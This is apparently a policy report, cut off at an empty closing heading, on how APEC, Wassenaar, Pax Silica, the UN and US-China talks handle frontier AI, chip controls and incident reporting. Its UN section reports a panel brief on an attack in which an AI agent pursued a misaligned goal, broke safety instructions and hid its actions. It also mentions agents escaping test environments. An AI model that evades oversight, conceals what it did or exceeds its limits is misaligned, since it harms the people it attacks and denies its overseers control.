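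APEC keeps out security issues more by habit than by written rule, and it has stretched its economic mandate before. Its leaders met in Shanghai less than six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and issued a statement against terrorism, which they could present as a threat to trade and travel. In 2002, APEC started a programme to protect ports, cargo and aviation. In Bangkok in 2003, the leaders promised to dismantle terrorist groups, enforce export controls against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and keep portable anti-aircraft missiles, which are military goods, away from terrorists. APEC also set up a counter-terrorism task force, which later became a permanent working group.

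So APEC can discuss security, and even export controls, when its members want to. But in 2003 the members were protecting themselves from outsiders whom none of them would defend, while American chip controls are aimed at China, a member with a veto. The 2003 case would be a much better precedent for a promise to keep AI hacking tools away from criminal gangs than for a rule about chips.

A civilian scope still helps rivals to meet. Trade and digital officials from Washington, Beijing and Taipei can attend the same meeting without their defence ministries approving every sentence, and they concede nothing about weapons or Taiwan's status by attending. Leaders separate topics in a similar way when they meet one-on-one. In its account of the Trump-Xi meeting in Shenzhen, China called for coordination on AI safety but didn't mention the chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump,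 Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Excluding military matters removes the subjects on which governments most need to reassure each other, including chips and models that can break into computer systems. A civilian forum would struggle to ask a government whether its intelligence agencies had such a model, though it can tell hospitals how to protect themselves from one.

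### The American rule of November 2026

The UN panel estimates that the United States has about five times as much top-end AI computing power as China. The US government also has influence over chips made abroad, because American export law covers many that are made with American technology.

On 16 November 2026, three days before APEC's leaders adopted their statement in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department released a rule on renting chips. American law already restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies. Guidance in May had confirmed that the restriction covered their subsidiaries abroad, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). But a Chinese company could still rent time on chips that someone else owned in a country such as Malaysia. The department had previously advised that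 selling computing capacity fell outside export law, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates the limit to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Both figures can be right because the newer chips do more than twice as much work.

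The limit is low compared with what training a frontier model requires. An H100 can perform nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might get 40% of that in practice, so 750 of them would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, a common legal threshold for frontier models, would take them more than ten years. Finishing in 90 days would require about 32,000 H100s. The rule therefore covers many customers who could not train a frontier model from scratch, though they could adapt an existing model or run one for many users.

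National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the other duties:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk of diversion to China.
- Buyers with an American parent company are exempt, but the exporter must file a monthly report naming the parties, the product, the quantity and its processing performance.
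- Data centres that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.
- Operators have to check who owns their customers, and a supplier must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). APEC's leaders promised the same day to keep investing in digital infrastructure. Four of the five named countries belong to both APEC and ASEAN, but the US government adopted the rule alone, and no forum had a say in it. The rule sits at step 5 of the decision scale because Washington can restrict imports or blacklist companies in response to countries that tolerate evasion.

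China's foreign ministry called the measure "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. Singapore's government was more restrained, saying it was studying the details, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). Companies there soon faced stalled shipments, according to The Business Times' *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls*, which also cites reports, unconfirmed by Singapore's government, that Nvidia and other suppliers had paused or reduced deliveries.

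American policy has also moved in more than one direction. In January 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed its policy and began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The November rule came from the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue it. Diplomats could spend a year negotiating a sentence about chips, only to find that the United States had already dropped the policy it described.

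### Pax Silica

A group of American partners might be a better place to discuss chip controls if China's membership prevents APEC from doing so. Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on supply chains, started in December 2025 with seven signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. It had 25 by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on spreading the use of AI. Taiwan endorsed the principles in its own statement. Like APEC's declarations, the founding text is non-binding.

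Ten of the participants signed a further declaration in San Francisco on 15 November. They resolved to set up working groups and proposed five, including one on security and one on supply chains. Because the group was not limited to civilian matters, the declaration could define sensitive technologies partly by whether their theft would give a hostile actor a "meaningful military or intelligence advantage" (the text is in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations*, 2026). The signatories also easily settled the terms that had delayed the APEC summit. Business Standard's *India, US, 8 other nations sign declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* (2026) explains that President Trump had ordered the American government to call AI "super intelligence". The signatories adopted his term and added a footnote saying that for some of them it means artificial intelligence. APEC's members could have used the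 same footnote, so their dispute was probably about more than vocabulary.

The money is harder to pin down than the signatures:

- In March 2026 the State Department said that it "intends, working with Congress," to allocate $250 million in foreign aid, according to Lokmat Times' *US State Department launches new USD 250 million Pax Silica Fund*.
- An official also described a consortium of investors with up to $1 trillion in assets under management, according to Bloomberg Government's *US to Put $250 Million Toward Supply Chain Investment Fund* (2026). That is what the investors manage in total, not what they have promised to spend on chips or minerals.
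- In June the United States committed $50 million to an application called PaxPass, which is meant to speed up shipments of AI goods. It also announced an economic zone in Kazakhstan and a training scheme with Stanford University, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026).
- The U.S. State Department (2026) then invited bids to build a "Silicon Highway" that would verify cargo digitally. It was still updating the bidding documents in mid-August. Panama's ports would try the system first.

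These are practical projects, and the Panama pilot would reach step 3 if it goes ahead. But most of what Pax Silica had produced by late 2026 was declarations, plans and calls for bids. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Jeffrey Bean lists the criticisms that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. He still considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind.

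Pax Silica membership didn't protect partners from American controls either. Singapore signed the San Francisco declaration one day before a US rule named it as a diversion risk. The same rule introduced a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates and made it harder for chip designers in Israel to have their chips made abroad, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Both countries were also signatories. A small group with a security mandate and no Chinese veto had therefore not produced common limits on chips, and the United States set the limits itself and applied them to its partners.

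### How the Wassenaar Arrangement changes its list

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is a forum where governments agree on export limits for conventional weapons and dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods with military uses. It has a small secretariat in Vienna and 42 members, including the United States, Russia, Japan, India and most of Europe, but not China. Like APEC, it works by consensus and creates no legal duty, but its whole purpose is security.

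Its main product is a list of goods that members agree to control. For computers, the list gives a speed above which an export needs a licence, and members have raised that figure as ordinary machines became faster. A change normally takes about a year:

1. A government proposes new wording with exact technical limits.
2. Engineers and licensing officials from the member states discuss it in an expert group and try to agree on a text.
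3. The members' annual meeting, usually in December, adopts the changes to which nobody objects.
4. Each government writes them into its own law, which can take many more months.
5. Each government then decides for itself whether to license a particular sale. Members tell each other about some refusals, but none can stop another's export.

The procedure is close to step 4 of the scale. It also shows again that the default outcome when talks fail matters a great deal. CoCom, the Western body that controlled exports to the Soviet bloc until 1994, required unanimous consent for exceptions, so any member could block a sale, whereas any member of Wassenaar can block a new control.

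Even members with similar interests have written bad controls. In 2013 they added software for breaking into computers to the control list, and security researchers complained that the wording could stop them from sharing details of flaws across borders. In 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. Controls on AI hacking tools would need the same exemptions, or they could block incident reports that governments want to receive.

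### What happened after Russia invaded Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Japan and others restricted exports to Russia within days. They acted under their own laws because Russia, as a member of Wassenaar, could have vetoed any joint decision there.

Updating the list also became difficult. Members still agreed on some changes, mostly modest, but proposals on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking failed. Western officials blamed Russia. The talks are confidential, so outsiders can't count the objections or rule out that other members had doubts too.

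Like-minded governments then adopted the blocked controls one by one. Spain acted in 2023, and Britain, France, Canada, Japan and others followed in 2024. In September 2024 the United States introduced its version, which covered quantum computers, some chipmaking equipment and machines for printing metal parts. American exporters could ship many of these goods without a licence to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. This gave other governments a reason to copy the rules without a treaty, and put those that didn't at a small disadvantage. The European Union added such items to its common list in September 2025, more than two years after Spain's decision.

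The United States, Japan and the Netherlands had already done something similar for the machines that make advanced chips. The United States restricted sales of these machines to China in October 2022, and the other two countries introduced their own controls in 2023. Three countries were enough because almost no others make the most advanced machines.

Wassenaar's experience is discouraging for APEC. The arrangement worked fairly well for 25 years while its members mostly aimed controls at outsiders, but it lost much of its usefulness when one member became the target. APEC would start with a member already targeted. Still, Wassenaar's expert work remained useful after the breakdown. Governments that copied each other's controls after 2022 could use the same technical language and a similar numbering system because they had spent decades writing one list together. If APEC or ASEAN agreed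 on how to count chips or describe a data centre, members could later use that work in arrangements elsewhere.

### Sharing computing power

Access to computing power is the issue a civilian forum is most likely to be able to decide. In 2024, the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI proposed a global fund that could, among other things, offer shared computing resources to developers in countries without enough of their own. Europe already has a working model called EuroHPC. Governments and the European Union jointly pay for supercomputers, and researchers apply for time on them.

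If 20 APEC economies bought 2,000 H100 chips and divided the time equally, the chips would cost $60 million at an assumed $30,000 each, excluding the building and electricity. That is twelve years of APEC's central funding. In 90 days the chips could perform about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a sixteenth of a training run of 10²⁶ operations. That is far too little for a frontier model, but plenty for testing released models in Thai or adapting one for a health service.

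The new American rule would not necessarily prevent this. China's share would be worth about 100 chips, well below the limit of 750. The location would matter more, because in Malaysia the chips would need an American licence unless a company with an American parent owned them. South Korea isn't one of the five named countries, and it is already paying for an Asia-Pacific AI Center.

Washington would have to tolerate a few Chinese users on American chips, and the next Congress might attack that arrangement even if the rule allows it. Beijing would have to let the operator keep ownership records on Chinese users and possibly show those records to an American supplier. China could easily refuse and offer its own hardware instead. According to Tanner and colleagues, it published an action plan for AI cooperation in July that includes "intelligent computing". Two half-funded facilities with different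 chips would serve poor countries less well than one, though a country that both governments were courting might get a better offer.

An opt-in group could start the scheme at step 3 without a decision by all 21 members. The participants would have to settle who pays, how to allocate computing time and what users may not do. Restricting use would raise the problem of civilian scope again, because somebody would have to check that a research group wasn't working for an army.

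### Reporting large training runs

A reporting scheme needs a threshold. Developers can estimate the operations in a training run by multiplying the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the tokens (fragments of text) in its training data, and then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under a threshold of 10²⁶. A developer could therefore avoid reporting by stopping training slightly early. The estimate also leaves out the computation models use to generate their own practice material, and a small model trained on a large one's answers can be more capable than its own operation count suggests.

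Several governments have used such thresholds anyway. A 2023 American executive order required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. That month, the outgoing Biden administration introduced export controls on the weights (the trained parameters) of closed models above the same threshold, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. The November 2026 rule rescinded those controls. In the European Union, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass 10²⁵ operations.

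A forum could ask each government to pass on the developer's name, the start date and the approximate size of every run above 10²⁶. That would be a step 4 procedure, and the AI institutes would learn from it which models to prepare for. But the United States and China would both have to concede a lot. The United States would have to require reports from its companies again and then tell China about most of the largest runs in the world. China would have to reveal how much computing power its developers use. If they had trained on smuggled American chips, an honest report could help Washington find the smugglers.

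Neither government could easily check the other's reports. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly save a snapshot of the model in training, which inspectors could compare with the developer's account of the run. Inspectors would need access to the chips, and neither Washington nor Beijing has agreed to anything like that. If the forum covered only civilian computing, a government could also avoid reporting a run by calling it military.

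Reporting on data centres is more realistic than reporting on training runs. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. The other three ASEAN countries named in the American rule could adopt the same form, listing each data centre's number and type of chips, its power supply, its operator and the owners of its largest customers. A good register might help local companies get their chips sooner, because the Commerce Department considers a country's export controls and its cooperation on enforcement when reviewing licence applications.

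Some members would object that ASEAN was policing for the United States. Indonesia, one of the four, has also joined the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization and would not want to single out Chinese customers. The form could avoid this by treating large customers of every nationality alike, and each government could keep its own register and decide what to show the Americans. China has no veto in ASEAN, but it can put pressure on its neighbours in other ways. The four could begin with the template, which is step 2, and add a yearly filing date later. A register would also help with incidents. If an AI agent attacked a bank from a data centre in Johor, Malaysian officials could look up who ran the data centre and ask them to cut the agent off.

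## What can the United Nations do that smaller forums cannot?

If the agent in Johor attacked a bank in Zambia, the register would be harder to use. Zambia has no seat in APEC, ASEAN, the OECD or the Network, so its officials might not know whom to call in Kuala Lumpur. Both countries belong to the United Nations, which also has two powers the smaller forums lack. The General Assembly can outvote a member that objects, and the Security Council can bind every state. On frontier AI, the Assembly has used its voting power to appoint a panel of experts, while the Council has so far only held meetings.

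### An expert panel and a yearly meeting

In resolution 79/325 of August 2025, the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The table gives the Assembly's rules for both. The members' dates come from a United Nations press account, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

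| | Scientific panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Assess existing research in one report a year, plus briefs on single topics | Discuss cooperation and share lessons for up to two days a year |
| Participants | 40 experts, who don't represent their governments | Governments, companies, researchers and civil society |
| Selection | The Secretary-General recommends a list and the Assembly appoints | The Assembly's president appoints two co-chairs |
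| Term | Three years, from 12 February 2026 | Meetings fixed for 2026 and 2027 |
| Decision rule | None in the resolution | None; the co-chairs write a summary |
| Money | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions | The same |

Secretary-General António Guterres picked the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations (2026). No more than two could share a nationality or an employer, and all had to disclose their financial, professional and personal interests. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

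The AI panel presents its report at the Dialogue, and governments can object to its findings but cannot edit them. In the UN's climate panel, by contrast, government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus. In return for the AI panel's independence, the Assembly asked for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, the panel may write that agents have escaped from test environments, but not that governments should therefore license developers.

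Both bodies could be short-lived. The Assembly may decide their future when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, its 2024 agreement on digital policy, in the session that opens in September 2027. By then the panel's members will have served only about half their terms.

### Outvoting the United States

No government asked for a vote when the Assembly created the panel, but the United States asked for one in February 2026 on Guterres's list of members. Its representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the remaining 72 members didn't vote.

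The American objection would have been enough to stop the appointments in APEC. The United States needed allies to block them in the Assembly, but the European Union, Canada, Australia and South Korea all welcomed the panel.

Winning the vote mattered because the panel can do most of its work without American help. It relies on existing research, and an American professor can serve on it even if the White House objects. Its estimate of each country's computing power is as useful to Kenya as it would have been with Washington's support. But if the same 117 governments had voted to give every AI institute 30 days with each new model before release, OpenAI could have ignored them. The panel is also financially vulnerable because it depends on existing UN resources for its staff, and the United States is responsible for 22% of the UN's regular budget, more than any other member.

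A more recent vote divided the members much more evenly. In late November 2026, Russia submitted a draft resolution on supporting the panel and the Dialogue to the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН: Россия добилась принятия резолюции по ИИ* gives 42 abstentions and lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. Brazil, India and China voted in favour, according to 72news' *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

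The American delegation thought the draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, complained that Russia was trying to influence another UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand objected mainly to the procedure. Since many opponents had welcomed the panel in February, they probably disliked the draft and its timing more than the panel itself.

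The full Assembly is due to vote on the draft in December. If it passes, the UN will have affirmed its role in AI against the wishes of at least seven of the Network's ten members, which have most of the world's experience testing frontier models.

### What came out of Geneva

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants.

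During six months of consultations beforehand, governments, companies, civil society groups and individuals sent in more than 1,500 written submissions. More than half came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group, according to *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026). Governments, unlike most other groups, understandably ranked capacity-building above safety. A government with few engineers and no large data centre struggles to use AI, let alone oversee it, and has almost no influence over how a developer in California trains a model.

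Governments did not negotiate a final text. The co-chairs, who are the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary of what they had heard. The abstract in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI could help development, provided countries weigh the risks and build their own capacity.
- Large gaps remain between countries in computing power, data, skills and institutions.
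- Governments and companies must respect human rights, and above all protect children, throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Compute therefore appears as something many countries lack. Participants called for more investment in it, according to CADE, but the four points don't specify an amount or a donor. They also don't mention testing frontier models or reporting incidents, although "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" was one of the meeting's four themes.

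The summary belongs at step 1 of the decision scale at most, because no government had to agree to the wording. It resembles the chair's statement that Peter O'Neill issued when APEC's leaders failed to agree in 2018, although the Geneva summary was planned from the start.

The next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, could produce something firmer, because its co-chairs have to hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" before the Assembly's review. The Assembly set no voting rule for these talks, so they will probably run by consensus. The drafters will then have to decide how much to concede to get the United States to sign, though it may never do so.

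### The case for giving every country a seat

Four years ago, five delegations mentioned AI in the UN General Assembly's annual debate. In September 2026, it came up in 128 of 194 statements, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Most of those speakers represented countries that don't build frontier models and won't soon.

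Supporters of the UN's work argue that these countries should help make the rules because they will live with the results. Guterres told the Security Council in November that the Dialogue gives every country a voice and the panel gives them all the same evidence, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Uruguay, speaking in February for China and the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, asked for their "fair inclusion" in shaping AI's future. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, also asked for financing and measurable progress in its statement, *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

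The argument about evidence has become easier to judge since 21 September, when the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the Hugging Face attack. The brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), appeared 26 days after OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research released their own reports. It describes three conditions that researchers had long warned about: an agent has a misaligned goal, is capable of pursuing it, and works in an environment that allows it to. The panel found that all three had occurred together in a real system.

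The panel considered two explanations. People may have neglected basic cybersecurity, or, more worryingly, current training methods may lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The panel didn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also didn't take the uncertainty as a sign that agents will stay controllable.

Not everyone likes this way of talking about agents. Two days later, Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that "anthropomorphic framing and sci-fi imagery" can stoke public fear, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). The panel's brief won't end that disagreement, but it gives ministries in countries without an AI institute an assessment that neither the developer nor the victim wrote.

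Universal membership also lets the UN run a worldwide directory of whom to contact about an intrusion, which no regional forum could offer. The next victim could be anywhere, and a warning is useless if nobody in the victim's country can receive it. The UN already has such a directory for cyberattacks. A working group open to all members agreed by consensus to create it, and it opened in May 2024. More than 100 governments have joined, and UN staff regularly send them test messages to see who answers. The directory is voluntary, but it is a working procedure, somewhere between steps 3 and 4. Governments could add a contact for AI incidents to it, and the Zambian bank's government would then know whom to call.

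### Slow, abstract and opposed by Washington

According to CADE, UN members agreed to set up the panel and the Dialogue in September 2024. They needed 11 months to settle the terms, almost six more to appoint the experts and another five to hold the first meeting. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, said in a comment on an earlier Security Council debate that many UN procedures date from an era of telegrams. Frederick Humphries, a Microsoft executive, told the Council in November 2026 that attackers now typically need less than 24 hours to turn a newly found software weakness into a working attack, according to EconoTimes. An annual meeting can't respond that quickly. The panel's September brief was much faster but still appeared 70 days after the attack ended.

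Aneja and Gupta, of the research group Digital Futures Lab, support the Dialogue but think it is too abstract. They argue that the participants and the panel seldom named the developer or government responsible for a harm. They also object to the assumption that more access to AI is always good, because it leaves out the question of who profits. In their view, researchers and campaigners have already documented many of the harms, so another discussion adds little. They want the Dialogue to work towards mandatory disclosure and enforceable limits.

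That would need powers the Dialogue doesn't have, as they acknowledge. Aneja and Gupta's more achievable idea is to give regulators tools such as incident-reporting systems and standards for government purchases. A small country's health ministry could copy a model contract clause on reporting intrusions without waiting for 192 other governments to agree.

The ban on policy advice limits the panel less than it seems to. The panel's brief reviews methods that already work in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, including incident reporting and independent scrutiny. Ministers who read that passage will have little need for a formal recommendation. The panel's members can also give their own views. Bengio told the Security Council that the dangers of AI are "real and imminent", according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

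Doubts about the panel's independence deserve more attention. Ukraine abstained in February because of Russia's nominee, who, according to the Ukrainian delegate, helps manage a large state-owned bank. One member among 40 can't change a report much alone, but the Assembly left the panel to decide how to handle disagreements. Britain urged the members to agree on rules for this and publish them. The Assembly also encouraged companies to donate money, which they must do publicly. But disclosure would not be much of a safeguard if a frontier developer paid for the staff who help assess its incidents.

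American opposition is the main limit on the UN's work on AI. President Trump rejected global control of AI at the General Assembly in September and again in Shenzhen. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, called existential risk an "ideological fixation", according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, published by CSIS, a Washington research institute. CSIS interprets his remarks as a wish to minimise the role of international bodies rather than to lead them against China.

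A new president might soften this position, but private companies would still hold most AI capabilities, which is the other obstacle that the Carnegie Endowment (2026) identifies. Even a friendly American government would have to persuade or compel its companies before a UN body could see an unreleased model.

### One central body or many?

Defenders of the UN often argue, more modestly, that it should coordinate the other bodies instead of replacing them. The Geneva co-chairs wrote of promoting "coherence and complementarity among existing initiatives", with the UN as the meeting place. Joris de Mooij of New York University's Center on International Cooperation likewise sees three kinds of activity: groups of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China, and the UN's new processes, where the first two might eventually come together.

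Some governments want to go much further. On 21 September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human control. Guterres welcomed their call to explore creating a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

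In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance Be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp draw on the history of other international bodies and see two main advantages in a single organisation. It would have more political influence than many small ones, and it would save governments effort, which matters most to poor countries that can't send staff to many separate meetings.

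A large organisation is slow to act and hard to change. For example, the first round of talks under the postwar trade agreement, in 1947, involved 23 countries and took about half a year, while the round that began in 1986 involved more than 120 and took over seven years. Cihon, Maas and Kemp also describe a trade-off between breadth and depth, in which strict duties keep countries from joining and a text that everybody can accept requires little.

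They think other effects depend on how a central body is designed. It might prevent forum shopping, in which a government chooses whichever organisation treats it best, but forum shopping can also help weak countries escape a body that strong ones dominate. They conclude that a badly designed central organisation could be worse than many separate ones. They expected the separate bodies to persist for the time being, and recommended watching whether these learned to organise themselves.

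The events of 2026 support much of this, including the trade-off between breadth and depth. The UN brought 163 delegations to Geneva and produced a summary, while the Network's ten members produced instructions that an engineer can follow.

The argument about effort is weaker. The Dialogue in Geneva, the Network's meeting in Seoul, the signing ceremony for the World AI Cooperation Organization and APEC's meetings in Chengdu all took place in July 2026, which is a lot for a small foreign ministry. But Zambia abstained on the Russian draft because developing countries had no secure funding to take part properly in the second Dialogue, and merging the meetings would not provide that funding.

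A central organisation's political weight depends on who joins. Without the United States, it would have little influence over most frontier developers, but a treaty that the United States could accept today would probably be very weak. Founding such an organisation now would risk the bad design that Cihon, Maas and Kemp warned about.

The separate bodies have coordinated on their own in some areas but not others. New York and California aligned their definitions of an incident, and governments copied one another's export controls when the Wassenaar Arrangement stalled. But in July, no forum appears to have passed on the warning about OpenAI's agents, although several had members who needed it.

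The case for centralising work at the United Nations is strongest for narrow jobs that need every country to take part and cost little, such as keeping a directory of contacts or producing a common account of the evidence. Testing needs skilled staff and access to models, and the few governments that have both can work faster without 180 others. Chip controls also suit a smaller group because they depend on a handful of suppliers.

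The UN could partly help with coordination. Its staff could compare the OECD's reporting form with the Californian and European rules and show a company how to report one incident to all three. But nobody would have to follow their advice, and the UN is itself complicated, with four of its offices and agencies providing the secretariat for a two-day Dialogue.

### The Security Council in September 2026

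The General Assembly limited the panel and the Dialogue to civilian AI, but the Security Council has no such limit. Its decisions can also bind all 193 UN members. A resolution needs votes from nine of the Council's 15 members and no veto from the five permanent members, which include the United States and China.

On 23 September, France used its Council presidency to hold a meeting on frontier AI. The Council had discussed AI in earlier years, but this was its first session specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The same day, Australia's prime minister, also in New York, told the public about the intrusion into the Medicare portal. OpenAI had informed his government 13 days earlier.

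The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face addressed the Council. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the most specific proposals. He asked for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, and international reporting of serious safety incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Clément Delangue of Hugging Face also wanted stronger standards for disclosing incidents. The Council therefore heard proposals on testing and incidents, two of the three subjects that consensus forums have struggled with, and it has the power to make rules on both.

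The governments didn't accept the offer. Kratsios wanted international cooperation to focus on sharing best practices and warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. Britain promised to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027, which would move the discussion to another forum without binding powers.

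The meeting produced no international agreement, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*. France had called it as a briefing, so a binding resolution was unlikely. Two months later, at a Council debate on technology and conflict, Guterres was still asking governments to agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to evaluate the risks. The Council's work on frontier AI hasn't reached step 1 on the decision scale, because its members have not adopted even a shared statement.

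The Council has made rules on a similar problem before. In resolution 1540 of 2004, its members, including the United States and China, unanimously required every state to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups. They also set up a committee to review governments' reports on those laws. Members could add a duty to stop people from using AI models to make such weapons, which would be close to the first of Amodei's proposals. This is more plausible than a Council decision on testing or chips, because neither the United States nor China wants terrorists to have a biological weapon.

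The Security Council is the only UN body that can impose a rule on AI. Its 15 members would vote on the rule, and the other 178 UN members would have to obey it. Either the United States or China could also veto it alone. This might make supporters who value the UN for its inclusiveness uncomfortable.

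## What can the great powers settle among themselves?

The United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution, so a rule on AI that binds every state would need both to agree. In 2026 they began direct talks on AI. By December they had promised to keep talking and to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but they had put very little in writing, and it was unclear whether the channel worked.

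### Two accounts of one agreement

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compares the two governments' accounts of the summit as a whole and finds that both claimed stability but meant different things by it. She calls this "a mutually useful ambiguity".

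The first AI talks took place in the United States in September, shortly before Xi's state visit. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side, according to UDN. Both men also handle trade, and *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) reports that the teams discussed AI during their economic and trade consultations. The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

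After the summit, each government published its own account. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a communication channel for "SI incidents", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's one-page account also includes a mechanism for AI incidents and gives November as the date for the next talks, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

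The difference in timing matters because the American wording is looser. The Korea Times wrote that "the next exchange" probably meant the meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen. On that reading, the two presidents could fulfil the promise by discussing AI for a few minutes, and officials would never have to hold a meeting with an agenda.

The governments also disagree about what they agreed to call the technology. The White House says both sides will use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. A Chinese spokesperson said only that China attaches importance to the American position and respects Washington's wording, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. In Chinese, the talks are called the China-US AI dialogue. Two months later, APEC's members were still arguing over the same two terms, which suggests that the United States and China, its two largest economies, had not settled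 the matter.

The two governments avoided that argument in September by publishing separate accounts. Each could use its own name for the dialogue and leave out whatever it disliked. But where the accounts differ, outsiders can't tell what the governments agreed. APEC's leaders can't publish separate accounts because they need a single text.

### Does the channel exist?

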